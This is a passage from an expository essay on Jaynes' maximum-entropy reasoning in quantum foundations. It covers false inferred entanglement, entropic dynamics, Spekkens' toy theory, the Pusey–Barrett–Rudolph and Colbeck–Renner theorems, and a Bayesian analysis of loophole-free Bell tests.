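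If these numbers came from a joint distribution, either the uncertainty left in C after we learn A and B or the information A and B share once we know C would have to be negative. Cerf and Adami allow the first in a quantum theory of information, where conditional entropies can be negative. They could not construct the joint quantum state that this would describe, and were unsure what it would mean physically. For Jaynes, entropy measured missing information about definite alternatives, so it could not be negative.

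The entropic inequality is a weaker test than CHSH because mutual information does not distinguish agreement from disagreement. A version for four settings has a limit of 2 bits. At the standard CHSH angles, each pair of outcomes has 0.40 bits of mutual information, so adding three terms and subtracting the fourth gives 0.80 bits. Quantum theory therefore satisfies the entropic inequality at the settings where it violates the CHSH limit most strongly.

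### Inferring entanglement that may not be there

Jaynes also applied his maximum-entropy rule to quantum states, where it does not need hidden causes. Horodecki, Horodecki and Horodecki found in *Jaynes principle versus entanglement* that the rule can produce quantum correlations the data do not require, though a follower of Jaynes might expect it to leave them out.

A state of two particles is separable, or unentangled, if it is a mixture of states in which each particle has its own quantum state. Let X be the product of the outcomes when both stations measure horizontally, and Z the product when both measure vertically. In quantum theory, the average of the operator √2(X + Z) equals the CHSH value for a particular choice of settings. Suppose an experimenter reports only this average, b.

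X and Z can each be +1 or −1. The four combinations correspond to the four fully entangled Bell states, Φ+, Φ−, Ψ+ and Ψ− (the singlet). A mixture of Bell states is entangled exactly when one of them has a weight above 1/2.

Knowing only b, the maximum-entropy rule treats X and Z as two independent coins, each with average m = b/(2√2). The weight of Φ+, for which both products are +1, is therefore

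((1 + m)/2)²

This exceeds 1/2 when b is greater than 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17. But a separable state can produce any b up to √2, or about 1.41. Between these values the rule infers entanglement that the data do not require.

For b = 1.3, m is about 0.46 and the weights are:

| Bell state | X | Z | Maximum entropy | Separable state with the most entropy | Rajagopal's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
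| Φ+ | +1 | +1 | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.460 |
| Φ− | −1 | +1 | 0.197 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| Ψ+ | +1 | −1 | 0.197 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| Ψ− | −1 | −1 | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Entropy, in bits | | | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.54 |

The rule selects the entangled state for an entropy gain of only 0.02 bits. An engineer who needs entanglement for secure communication might then rely on pairs that have none. Horodecki and colleagues therefore recommend first minimising entanglement and then using entropy to choose among the remaining states. They note that the problem doesn't arise if we know only the weight of the singlet state, because both methods then give the same answer.

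Despite its false entanglement, the inferred state does not violate Bell's inequality. Its CHSH value is at most 1.3 for any choice of settings, so a local model could reproduce any CHSH test on it. But the example shows that the rule does not inherently favor descriptions without quantum correlations.

Todd Brun and two founders of QBism, Caves and Schack, defended Jaynes' rule. *Additional information decreases the estimated entanglement using the Jaynes principle* (Nagata, 2008) reports their view that the maximum-entropy state is preferable when there is no further information, because in some sense most states that fit the data are entangled. This is a good defence of the rule as a best guess, but it does not help the engineer, who needs a guarantee.

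Nagata's own calculation raises a harder problem. If we also learn the average x of X, the weight of Φ+ becomes

((1 + m)/2)² − ((x − m)/2)²

For b = 1.3 and x = 0.85, the weight is 0.49, so the inferred state is no longer entangled. New information about x can lower the weight but never raise it, which is the Friedman–Shimony objection again. Caticha's defence also applies, since someone who knows that X matters separately should have included it among the constraints from the start.

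### Attempts to repair the rule

Rajagopal (1999), in *Quantum Entanglement and the Maximum Entropy States from the Jaynes Principle*, kept maximum entropy but constrained the average of the CHSH operator's square as well as the average of the operator itself. He set the average of the square to 2√2 b, the smallest value compatible with b. That choice gives Ψ− zero weight, as in the last column of the table. The inferred state is then entangled only if b exceeds √2, where no separable state fits.

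Rajagopal's reason was that experimenters judge the accuracy of an average by its spread, which should be as small as possible. But the spread of individual results is a property of the particles, and experimenters can make an average as accurate as they like by measuring more pairs, without reducing that spread. If nobody has measured the average of the square, setting it to its minimum adds information nobody has, which Jaynes designed his rule to avoid.

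The repair also fails for other quantities. In *On the "Fake" Inferred Entanglement Associated with the Maximum Entropy Inference*, Batle, Casas and colleagues consider an operator that can be scaled to have the value 1 for both Φ+ and the ordinary state with the left spin down and the right spin up. Its value is zero when these spins are reversed and negative for Φ−. Minimising the average of its square removes Φ−, but maximum entropy then gives equal weight to Φ+ and the down-up state. If the operator's average is 0.95, each has a weight of 0.475, and the result is entangled. Yet a mixture of the down-up and up-down states, with weights 0.95 and 0.05, fits both constraints and is not entangled.

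Jizba and Korbel suggest replacing the entropy itself. They argue that the usual axioms for consistent inference allow a family of entropies with a parameter q, and that Shannon's, with q = 1, is the only choice if we also require unrelated systems to have independent distributions. With q = 2, the weight of Φ+ at b = 1.3 is 0.48, so the false entanglement disappears. However, this entropy introduces correlations where the constraints contain none. For example, if we score heads as +1 and tails as −1, and know only that two ordinary coins each average 0.46, it makes two heads less probable than if the tosses were independent.

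The maximum-entropy rule produces false entanglement because it treats X and Z as independent, however the experimenters measure them. Jizba and Korbel instead blame the CHSH operator, which nobody can measure directly at separate stations. But Horodecki and colleagues obtained the same false entanglement from data that two distant experimenters could collect separately and compare by telephone.

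### Entropic dynamics

The most ambitious use of Jaynes' method in this area tries to derive quantum theory itself. In *The Entropic Dynamics approach to Quantum Mechanics* (Caticha, 2019), particles always have definite but unknown positions, and the wave function describes our knowledge of them. This is close to the programme Jaynes wanted, in which ordinary probability describes our knowledge of real facts.

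Caticha assumes that particles move continuously, so that he can build any motion from very short steps. For each step, he needs the probability that particles at positions x will move to nearby positions x′. He starts with a prior that makes small steps in all directions equally probable and contains no correlations between particles. He then maximises entropy relative to this prior, subject to a constraint on the expected change in a function φ(x₁, x₂, …), which he calls the drift potential. Leaving out electromagnetic forces, the average step of particle n is

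⟨Δxₙ⟩ = (α′/αₙ) ∂φ/∂xₙ

where α′ and αₙ are Lagrange multipliers. Random fluctuations, independent for each particle, add to this average.

To get from single steps to quantum theory, Caticha also needs a rule for how φ changes with time. He treats the probabilities and φ (adjusted to form the phase of the wave function) as coordinates of an abstract space, and requires their motion to preserve two of the space's geometrical structures. One is the structure used in classical mechanics to derive equations of motion from an energy function. The other is a natural measure of distance between probability distributions, extended to include phases. The result is the linear Schrödinger equation.

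Nonlocality enters through φ, a single function of the positions of all the particles, however far apart they are. Suppose two particles move along a line and φ = kx₁x₂. The average step of the first particle is then proportional to x₂, the position of the second at the same moment. If φ were a sum of one function of x₁ and another of x₂, each particle would drift independently of the other. Entangled states need a φ that does not split in this way.

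Within each step, all dependence between the particles comes from the constraint rather than from maximizing entropy, because the prior contains no correlations and the fluctuations are independent. Caticha acknowledges that the physical origin of the drift potential is unknown, but defends assuming it because this one assumption accounts for many features of quantum theory, including entanglement. If we reduce the fluctuations to zero, the particles follow the paths of the nonlocal de Broglie–Bohm theory.

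Supporters of the approach acknowledge this. *Generalized Galilean Transformations and the Measurement Problem in the Entropic Dynamics Approach* (2011) calls entropic dynamics a nonlocal theory because it describes the whole system at once in the space of all the particles' positions. Later versions keep the same kind of constraint. *Entropic Dynamics approach to Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2025) changes how displacements are measured but still uses one potential for all the particles. *What is ontic and what is epistemic* (2025) introduces two potentials to describe spin. In *Entropic Dynamics approach to Quantum Electrodynamics* (2025), the potential depends on both the particles and the electromagnetic field.

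*Do psi-ontology theorems prove that the wave function is not epistemic?* (2019) develops a variant of Caticha's theory and accepts a preferred frame of reference, a single correct standard for which distant events happen at the same time. According to the paper, Bell's theorem requires every realistic interpretation of quantum theory to accept such a frame.

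## How much of quantum theory follows from limited knowledge of a local reality

Entropic dynamics derives quantum theory from limited knowledge, but it needs nonlocal facts. If the facts must be local, limited knowledge still explains a surprising amount of quantum theory, including the original experiment of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, but it cannot explain violations of Bell's inequality.

### Two quantum states for one reality

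Suppose one person knows only that a die shows an even number, and another knows only that it shows less than four. Their descriptions differ, but both are correct if the die shows 2. Jaynes thought two quantum states might describe the same real situation in this way. Einstein had argued similarly, in a letter to Erwin Schrödinger, that one real state of a distant system can have many equally justified quantum states.

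Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph (2011) make the idea precise in *On the reality of the quantum state*, using a definition by Nicholas Harrigan and Robert Spekkens. Preparing a particle in the quantum state ψ puts it in some real state λ, with a probability distribution that depends on ψ. If the distributions for two quantum states overlap, any λ in the overlap is compatible with both, and the quantum state is only information about the particle. If no two distributions overlap, λ determines the quantum state, which is then a property of the particle, just as a classical particle's energy is a property determined by its position and momentum.

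### Spekkens' toy theory

*In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* (Spekkens, 2007) uses a small imaginary world to explore what follows if knowledge is always incomplete. Each system is in one of four real states, 1 to 4. Two yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it 1 or 2?" and "Is it 1 or 3?", are enough to identify the state. The rule is that someone who knows as much as possible has the answers to exactly half the questions needed to identify a system's state. For a single system, that person knows only that the state is one of a particular pair.

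There are six such pairs, and they correspond to spin +1 and spin −1 along three perpendicular directions:

| Measurement | Real states that give +1 | Real states that give −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| First horizontal direction | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Second horizontal direction | 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, measurements must disturb the system. Suppose we know that the state is 1 or 2, and a measurement along the first horizontal direction gives +1. The state must have been 1. If the measurement had not changed it, we would now know the state exactly, which the rule forbids. The measurement must therefore swap states 1 and 3 half the time, and we can't know whether it did. Afterwards we know only that the state is 1 or 3. A vertical measurement would have given +1 for certain before, but now it gives either result with probability 1/2. The order of the measurements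 therefore matters, as it does in quantum theory.

The toy theory also has a counterpart of superposition, the feature of quantum theory that led Jaynes to look for a deeper set of possibilities behind quantum probabilities. The four states are a simple example of such a set. A superposition of "up" (1 or 2) and "down" (3 or 4) leaves one state from each pair possible. If those states are 1 and 3, a horizontal measurement gives +1 for certain. If we merely did not know whether the spin was up or down, all four states would be possible.

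An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and the toy theory explains this by counting. A copying machine would receive a system known to be in "3 or 4" or in "1 or 3", together with a blank system in "1 or 2", and leave both systems in the first one's original condition. Before the copying, two joint states are compatible with both possible inputs: 3 with 1, and 3 with 2. Afterwards, only 3 with 3 is compatible with both possible outputs. A reversible process can only rearrange the joint states, so it cannot reduce the number compatible with both possibilities from two to one.

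Distant systems can also be perfectly correlated. Suppose a source puts two systems in the same real state, but nobody knows which of the four it is. We then know two of the four answers about the pair, both about how the systems are related. If both are in state 1 and Alice measures hers vertically, she finds +1 and infers that Bob's is in state 1 or 2. If she measures horizontally, she infers that his is in state 1 or 3. Bob's system stays in state 1 throughout, so Alice's choice affects only what she learns. If Bob swaps the labels on his outcomes, the correlations match those of the singlet state for these three directions.

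The toy theory is a working model of Jaynes' explanation of distant correlations, and Bell's limit still applies to it. The real state of each system fixes its outcomes, and the source prepares that state independently of the settings. If each station measures at either 0° or 90°, the toy theory and quantum theory both give a CHSH value of magnitude 2. The quantum violation needs settings 45° apart, for which the toy theory has no measurement. Adding one would not produce a violation, because the local state would still determine its result.

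Spekkens doesn't offer the toy theory as a replacement for quantum theory. Four states would be far too few for that, since Lucien Hardy showed that a model of even one spin needs infinitely many to distinguish all possible directions. Spekkens counts the resemblances as evidence that quantum states describe knowledge, but admits he has no good answer to what that knowledge is about.

### Classical mechanics with a limit on knowledge

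The same approach works much better for position and momentum. Bartlett, Rudolph and Spekkens (2011), in *Reconstruction of Gaussian quantum mechanics from Liouville mechanics with an epistemic restriction*, start with classical particles, which always have a definite position q and momentum p. They then restrict what anyone can know about them. The first restriction is an uncertainty limit,

Δq Δp ≥ ħ/2

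where Δq and Δp are the spreads in our knowledge of q and p, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The second is that our probability distribution must have the largest entropy among all those with the same averages, spreads and correlations.

The second restriction leads to the same calculation as for Jaynes' die, except that the constraints now concern the averages of q, p, q², p² and qp. The probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of a quadratic expression in q and p, which makes it a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

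Bartlett and colleagues proved that the resulting theory makes the same predictions as a part of quantum theory called Gaussian quantum mechanics. This part covers states with bell-shaped distributions, measurements of position, momentum and their combinations, and simple motions such as those of free particles and particles on springs. It also includes teleportation, which transfers a quantum state between distant particles using a correlated pair and an ordinary message.

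The theory also explains how a measurement disturbs a particle. To measure position, we let the particle push a probe by an amount that depends on where the particle is. The probe pushes back and changes the particle's momentum by an amount that depends on the probe's momentum. We can read the result accurately only if we know the probe's starting position, and the uncertainty limit then prevents us from knowing the probe's momentum. The change in the particle's momentum is therefore unpredictable, even though the process is deterministic.

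Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen considered two particles whose positions are equal and whose momenta are opposite. In the restricted classical theory, the distribution is

μ(q₁,p₁,q₂,p₂) ∝ δ(q₁ − q₂) δ(p₁ + p₂)

where δ is zero unless the quantity in brackets is zero. We know how the particles are related but nothing about either one alone. The second particle has a definite position and momentum all along, and Alice's measurement on the first only tells her one of them.

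Einstein and colleagues were right that a local explanation of this experiment is possible, and Jaynes' distinction between inference and influence fully resolves the puzzle here. This is consistent with Bell's theorem, because these position and momentum measurements do not violate any Bell inequality. The conflict with local explanations arose after Bohm replaced position and momentum with spin, which allowed Bell to compare settings at intermediate angles.

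In this reconstruction, maximum entropy is a law about what anyone can ever know, whereas Jaynes used it to draw conclusions from the information available, and people were free to gather more. Bartlett and colleagues justify the law on the grounds that the theory resembles quantum theory less without it. Physicists can prepare quantum states in the laboratory that break this law. The theory also lacks interference, discrete energy levels and violations of Bell's inequality.

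Matzkin (2007), in *Local hidden-variables can account for EPR quantum correlations*, tried to extend the idea of disturbance to spin and cited Jaynes in support. Each particle has a hidden direction λ. A measurement along b adds a random disturbance to the component of λ along b, and repeats this until the total passes a threshold. Matzkin calculated that two settings 45° apart give opposite outcomes with probability 0.854, as in quantum theory. But under these rules a particle with λ within 90° of b can only give +1, and any other can only give −1. The model is therefore Bell's 1964 model, which gives a probability of 0.75.

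The directions still undecided after one round lie mostly at large angles to b, so it is a mistake to assume that they are spread as evenly as before. If we kept only the particles that the first disturbance decides, the probability would be 0.854, but half the particles would be missing. Nicolas and Bernard Gisin's model uses missed detections in this way.

### The Pusey–Barrett–Rudolph theorem

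Pusey and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, quantum states cannot merely describe knowledge of hidden facts, even if we give up locality in response to Bell's theorem. They quote Jaynes' remark about the omelette to explain why the question matters. The first assumption is that every isolated system has a real state, which fixes the probabilities of measurement results. The second is that systems prepared separately have statistically independent real states. Any model that satisfies both and reproduces the quantum predictions must give different quantum states distributions over real states that do not overlap. The theorem concerns pure states, which contain the most information that quantum theory allows.

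The simplest proof uses a spin that points up and a spin that points right. Suppose their distributions overlap, so that each preparation produces a λ in the overlap with probability at least q. Two machines each prepare one particle, either "up" or "right". Since the machines are independent, both particles are in the overlap with probability at least q², in which case their real states are compatible with all four combinations of preparations.

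Next, someone brings the particles together and makes a joint measurement with four possible outcomes. The quantum probabilities are:

| Preparations | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Up, right | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right, up | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right, right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each of the four preparations makes one outcome impossible, and every outcome is impossible for one of them. When both particles are in the overlap, the result cannot depend on which preparation took place, because their real states do not contain that information. Some outcome has to occur, so the model must sometimes produce one that quantum theory forbids.

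In Spekkens' toy theory, "up" means that a system is in state 1 or 2, and "right" means that it is in state 1 or 3, so both preparations allow state 1. If two systems are each prepared as "up" or "right", both are in state 1 in a quarter of trials. Whichever outcome we assign to that joint state can occur after all four joint preparations, so the toy theory cannot contain this measurement.

The proof extends to any two spin directions if we prepare enough particles. For directions at an angle δ, the number n must satisfy

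2^(1/n) − 1 ≤ tan(δ/4)

Two particles are enough at 90°, but directions 20° apart need nine.

Real measurements never give probabilities of exactly zero, so Pusey and colleagues also allow for errors. Let ω be the size of the overlap, which is 0 for separate distributions and 1 for identical ones. With two particles, the probabilities of the four forbidden results must add up to at least ω². If none of them exceeds ε, then ω² is at most 4ε. In general,

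ω ≤ 2ε^(1/n)

An error of 1% limits the overlap between "up" and "right" to 0.2. For directions 20° apart, the same limit would require errors below one in a billion. An experiment must also count every trial. Otherwise, the forbidden results could be missing only because the measuring device gives no result when the preparation is unclear.

### Are separate preparations independent?

Most of the debate concerns the independence assumption. *Einstein's 1935 Letters to Schrödinger and Popper* (2025) describes it as requiring two devices to operate separately, with no causal coordination relevant to the experiment. The assumption seems harmless, and Pusey and colleagues compare it to the free choice of settings in Bell's theorem. They concede that models without this assumption can still treat quantum states as information, but find those models extremely contrived.

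Del Santo and Gisin think the assumption is stronger than it looks, because it also requires that the real states carry no instructions for a possible later joint measurement of the particles. They add that, even without the assumption, overlapping distributions explain little. Overlap is appealing partly because it would explain why no measurement can reliably tell "up" from "right". But other physicists have proved that, for systems with at least four distinguishable states, overlap can account for only an arbitrarily small part of this difficulty.

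Myrvold (2019), in *On the Status of Quantum State Realism*, proves a version of the theorem from a weaker assumption and argues that there is no evidence against the reality of quantum states. Spekkens treats the success of his toy theory as such evidence, but Myrvold has the better case. Although the toy theory explains disturbance and the impossibility of copying without real quantum states, a theory with real quantum states predicts the same effects.

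Physicists have also combined the theorem with Wigner's thought experiment about a friend in a sealed laboratory, to ask whether a choice made inside the laboratory is a fact for everyone (*Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios*, 2026; *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, 2026).

The theorem counts against Jaynes' suggestion that two quantum states might describe the same real situation, but not against his view of probability. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, for example, the quantum state is real, but the probabilities of outcomes still express our ignorance of the particles' positions. The theorem does not affect QBists, who deny that there is a λ for the quantum state to describe.

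### Could another theory predict more?

Jaynes hoped for a theory that would predict individual results better than quantum theory can. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner proved, given a strong assumption about free choice, that no extra information could improve the predictions. Their proof covers any information that is available at any time and does not change, whether or not it is a classical hidden variable.

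Their argument extends the CHSH experiment to more settings. Alice and Bob share singlet pairs, and Bob reverses his outcomes so that equal settings give equal results. We spread 2N directions evenly over half a turn and assign them alternately to Alice and Bob, starting with Alice. Results for neighbouring directions disagree with probability sin²(45°/N). The first and last directions are nearly opposite, so their results agree with the same small probability. Adding up all 2N of these probabilities gives

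I = 2N sin²(45°/N)

Now suppose that some extra information changes the probability that Alice's first setting gives +1 from 1/2 to p. If two results disagree with probability d, their probabilities of being +1 can differ by at most d. We can follow this from one direction to the next until we reach Bob's last setting, whose result is almost always the opposite of Alice's first. So p must be close to 1 − p, and averaging over everything the extra information might be gives

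average of |2p − 1| ≤ I

Someone with the information can therefore guess Alice's result correctly with probability at most (1 + I)/2:

| Settings per station, N | I | Best chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.793 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.562 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.506 |

For N = 2, the directions are the standard CHSH angles, and the limit already rules out the certainty that Jaynes wanted. As N grows, the advantage disappears. Experiments have separately ruled out a model by the physicist Anthony Leggett, in which hidden variables made some individual results more likely than others.

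Each step along the chain assumes that, given the extra information, Bob's setting makes no difference to Alice's probabilities. Colbeck and Renner derive this from their version of free choice, in which a setting must be independent of everything outside its future light cone, the region that light from the choice could reach. The setting must therefore be jointly independent of the extra information and the distant results. Setting independence in Bell's theorem requires only that the settings be independent of λ.

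Del Santo and Gisin report the objection that this rules out hidden-variable theories, such as de Broglie–Bohm theory, in which people choose freely in the ordinary sense and cannot send signals faster than light. Defenders answer that a free choice should be correlated only with things it could have caused, and that Bell described free variables as having "implications only in their future light cones".

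The critics are right that the assumption goes beyond free choice, since it also excludes hidden influences between the stations, which is part of what Bell meant by locality. *Is the quantum state real?*, a 2014 review, finds Colbeck and Renner's assumptions less convincing than those of Pusey and colleagues. Extending the proof from the singlet to all pure quantum states requires a further assumption about how a deeper theory would represent quantum processes, which critics have also questioned.

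Even so, the result narrows Jaynes' options further than Bell's theorem does. Bell's factorization condition also requires that the distant outcome add no information. Colbeck and Renner do not assume this, so their theorem covers nonclassical theories as well. *Clearing Up "Clearing Up Mysteries"* concludes that the theorem "all but eliminates" the more informative theory Jaynes hoped for, though O'Connor suspects Jaynes would have kept looking. To do so consistently, Jaynes would have had to let a distant setting affect the measurement result, as in de Broglie–Bohm theory, or give up the free choice he had granted Bell.

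## What the experiments show when read as Bayesian evidence

Colbeck and Renner's theorem, like Bell's, matters only if the quantum predictions are correct, which experiments have to establish. When Jaynes wrote about Bell in 1989, the experiments of Alain Aspect and colleagues still left room for doubt. Later experiments have removed most of that doubt, and we can weigh them as Jaynes would have, by how much they change the odds between hypotheses.

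### What Aspect's experiments left open

In 1982 Aspect's group switched the settings while the photons were in flight, but the switching was not random, so a local theory could in principle have anticipated it. The detectors also missed most of the photons, so the group had to assume that the detected pairs were a fair sample of all the pairs. Gill remarks that many experimenters proudly displayed a negative cosine curve, but that local models can produce one with a smaller amplitude, so the important measurement is the amplitude when no trials are discarded.

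Other groups closed these gaps one at a time. Weihs and colleagues used fast random settings in 1998 but detected only a small fraction of the photons. In 2001 Mary Rowe and colleagues measured trapped ions efficiently, but the ions were only a few micrometres apart, so a signal could have passed between them.

### The loophole-free tests

In *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015) reported the first test to close the locality and detection loopholes at once. Two laboratories in Delft, 1.3 km apart, each held a single electron in a diamond. Each electron emitted a photon, and the two photons met at a third station. A particular pattern of detections signalled that the electrons were entangled. Only about one attempt in 150 million succeeded, so 245 trials took 220 hours. The laboratories chose random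 settings and finished measuring within 4.27 microseconds, before light could travel from one to the other. Every signalled trial counted, so lost photons could not bias the result.

Two groups soon followed with photons. Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues (2015), in *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, worked in the basement of Vienna's Hofburg castle. Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues (2015), in *A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, worked in Boulder, Colorado. Each station had one detector and recorded + if it registered a photon and 0 if not, so a missed photon counted as an outcome.

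The limit for such an experiment comes from the Hardy argument. Any pair that would set off both detectors at settings a and b would also give at least one of the three results that the argument forbids, so local realism with free settings requires

P(++|a,b) ≤ P(+0|a,b′) + P(0+|a′,b) + P(++|a′,b′)

In Boulder's main run, the event on the left happened 6,378 times and the three on the right happened 2,825, 2,818 and 106 times, or 5,749 in all. Under local realism, each of these 12,127 events has at most an even chance of being the left-hand kind. The probability that a fair coin would land heads at least 6,378 times in 12,127 tosses is about six in a billion.

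Rosenfeld, Burchardt and colleagues in Munich used single rubidium atoms and a signalling scheme like Delft's in *Event-Ready Bell Test Using Entangled Atoms Simultaneously Closing Detection and Locality Loopholes* (2016). They saw a first violation in November 2015 and collected their main data the following April. In 2023 Simon Storz and colleagues in Zurich used superconducting circuits joined by a 30-metre cooled link.

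| Test | Entangled systems | Separation | Trials | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft | Electrons in diamond | 1.3 km | 245 | S = 2.42 ± 0.20 | 0.039 |
| Vienna | Photons | 58 m | 3.5 billion | Left side exceeds right by 7.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder | Photons | Separate parts of one building | 177 million | 6,378 events against 5,749 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Munich | Rubidium atoms | 398 m | 10,000 | S = 2.221 ± 0.033 | 2.57 × 10⁻⁹ |
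| Zurich | Superconducting circuits | 30 m | Over 1 million | S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |

The p-values in the table allow for particles with memory, but they still assume that the clocks and distance measurements are accurate, that each outcome is final once the equipment records it, and that the random number generators are independent of the particles. Shalm and colleagues combined two physical generators with digits of π and bits from films such as *Back to the Future*. They also calculated that their p-value would rise to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ if a local system could guess each setting with probability 0.5015 instead of 0.5.

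Results vary from run to run. Rosenfeld and colleagues announced one run in advance and published each event as it arrived. That run gave a p-value of 0.0267, far weaker than the 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁶ they got by pooling all their data from seven months, over 55,000 events.

### From p-values to odds

A p-value is the probability, if local realism is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that local realism is true, and no rival theory enters the calculation. A Bayesian compares two hypotheses by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the actual data under one divided by their probability under the other. Then

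odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

Suppose, for example, that players win 85% of 10,000 rounds of the CHSH game. The quantum maximum is a win rate of 0.854, and the best local rate is 0.75. Each win multiplies the odds in favour of the quantum rate by 0.854/0.75, and each loss multiplies them by 0.146/0.25. The average change in the natural logarithm of the odds is therefore

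0.85 ln(0.854/0.75) + 0.15 ln(0.146/0.25) ≈ 0.030

per round. Over 10,000 rounds this adds up to about 297, which is a Bayes factor of roughly 10¹²⁹. Someone who began by thinking the local rate a trillion times more probable would end up favouring the quantum rate by 10¹¹⁷ to 1.

For these data the p-value is about 10⁻¹³¹, so it gives much the same impression. With few trials, the two can differ considerably. The Delft group won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80%. From calibration measurements they had predicted S = 2.30, which corresponds to a win rate of 0.7875. The Bayes factor for that prediction against the best local rate is

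(0.7875/0.75)¹⁹⁶ × (0.2125/0.25)⁴⁹ ≈ 5

Treating the Delft p-value of 0.039 as odds of 25 to 1 against local realism overstates the evidence fivefold. Someone who favoured local realism by 20 to 1 before the Delft run should still have favoured it by 4 to 1 afterwards. The later tests provide much stronger evidence. If a hypothesis had predicted the win rate seen in Munich, about 77.8%, the Bayes factor for it over local realism would be about a billion. The corresponding figure for the Zurich data is over 10¹⁰⁰.

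A Bayes factor depends on exactly what the rival hypothesis predicts. The Zurich group won 75.9% of their rounds. A perfect source and perfect instruments would win 85.4%, and the data favour the local rate over that prediction by more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ to 1. This does not show that quantum theory is wrong, because quantum theory predicts a lower rate for real circuits, which are noisy. But a fair comparison has to include a quantum description of the actual equipment, whereas a p-value against local realism can be calculated without one.

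Memory does not undermine these odds. Let q be the predicted win rate, above 3/4, and let w be a local model's chance of winning the next round, given everything that has happened so far. The expected factor by which that round multiplies the odds against the local rate is

w(q/0.75) + (1 − w)(1 − q)/0.25

This equals 1 when w is 3/4 and is smaller when w is lower. The odds are therefore another running score that cannot rise on average if the particles are local. In that case, the chance that the odds ever exceed K is at most 1/K, a limit closely related to the binomial bound.

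### Why nobody should be that certain

A factor of 10¹²⁹ does not justify odds of 10¹²⁹ to 1, and Jaynes explained why in his book. He discussed a telepathy experiment in which a woman guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when chance would give one in five. The probability of doing this by luck is about 10⁻¹³⁹, yet the result did not convince Jaynes that telepathy was real. Error or deception would explain the score just as well, and he had considered them more probable than telepathy from the start, so they were still more probable after the data had ruled out luck.

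Giustina and colleagues similarly write of their own p-value that systematic or human error, not the statistics, limits confidence in the experiment. A fault that imitated the quantum result would predict the data as well as quantum theory does, so more trials on the same equipment would not make the fault less credible relative to quantum theory. Repeating the experiment with different equipment does make it less credible, because a single fault is unlikely to affect diamonds, photons, atoms and superconducting circuits alike. Agreement across these systems is therefore stronger evidence against such a fault than a far smaller p-value from one laboratory would be.

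### A Bayesian analysis of the real data

In *Very strong evidence in favor of quantum mechanics* (2018), Gu, Li and colleagues applied Bayes' theorem to the counts recorded in the Delft, Vienna, Boulder and Munich experiments, including a second Delft run on the same equipment. Each experiment has four pairs of settings and four possible results for each pair, which gives sixteen counts. The possible probabilities behind those counts fall into three regions: those that only quantum theory allows, those that only local hidden variables allow, and those that both allow. Gu and colleagues asked whether the data made each region more or less probable.

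They thought an honest prior would strongly favour quantum theory, given its record, and chose not to use one. Instead they generated a million sets of probabilities from random quantum states and another million from random local models, each of which assigns weights to the 16 lists of predetermined results. They adjusted the two procedures so that, with perfect detectors, both gave the same distribution for any single pair of settings.

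The results for Boulder depended heavily on how often a laser pulse produced a pair of photons:

| Region | Prior probability | After the data, pair rate 0.0005 | After the data, pair rate 0.000722 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum theory only | 0.0006 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.503 | 1 | 0 |
| Local hidden variables only | 0.497 | 0 | 0 |

The Boulder group had published a pair rate of about 0.0005. With that value, the data were over 650 orders of magnitude more probable under the best local model than under the best quantum state. Gu and colleagues concluded that the published rate was inaccurate and estimated a rate of 0.000722 from the counts. With that rate, they found that the data were eleven orders of magnitude more probable under quantum theory. The Vienna data needed a similar correction.

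The correction is reasonable, because the published rate was approximate and the Boulder group had not needed an accurate one for their p-value. But it looks suspicious, because the chosen rate is the one that suits quantum theory best, which gives the theory an extra adjustable number. A stricter Bayesian analysis would average over a prior on the possible rates. If that prior covered a range a thousand times wider than the values that fit, quantum theory's advantage would shrink by a factor of about a thousand but would still be roughly eight orders of magnitude.

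The prior matters more in the Delft analysis. In the first run, the best quantum state made the data only 7.2 times as probable as the best local model did, but the combined probability of the two regions open to local models fell from 0.85 to less than 2 × 10⁻⁷, a shift in the odds by a factor of about 30 million. Most of that factor comes from the way Gu and colleagues drew their local models. Their procedure typically gives most of the weight to about three of the 16 lists, whereas the local model closest to the quantum correlations spreads its weight evenly over eight, so few of the random models came close to that one. For a local realist who had assumed that model from the start, the data would shift the odds against local realism by a factor of about 5 or 7.

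Gu and colleagues checked their prior for bias by drawing a thousand local models from the "local only" region of that same prior and simulating data from each. The Delft analysis wrongly favoured the "quantum only" region in just 8 cases. This shows that typical local models would rarely mislead the analysis, but not how it would treat a local model designed to imitate quantum theory. The second Munich run does not have this weakness, because even the best local model was 6.5 × 10¹⁵ times worse than the best quantum state. The analysis also assumes independent trials, so the p-values remain the safer guide to local models with memory.

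### Testing causal models on unseen data

Once local models with free settings have failed, the relevant odds are those between the remaining explanations. Daley, Resch and Spekkens (2021), in *Experimentally adjudicating between different causal accounts of Bell inequality violations*, compared some of these explanations by how well they predict new data. They measured entangled photons with six settings at each station, for ten seconds at each of the 36 combinations. They ran the whole experiment twice, then fitted each model to the first set of data and tested its predictions on the second.

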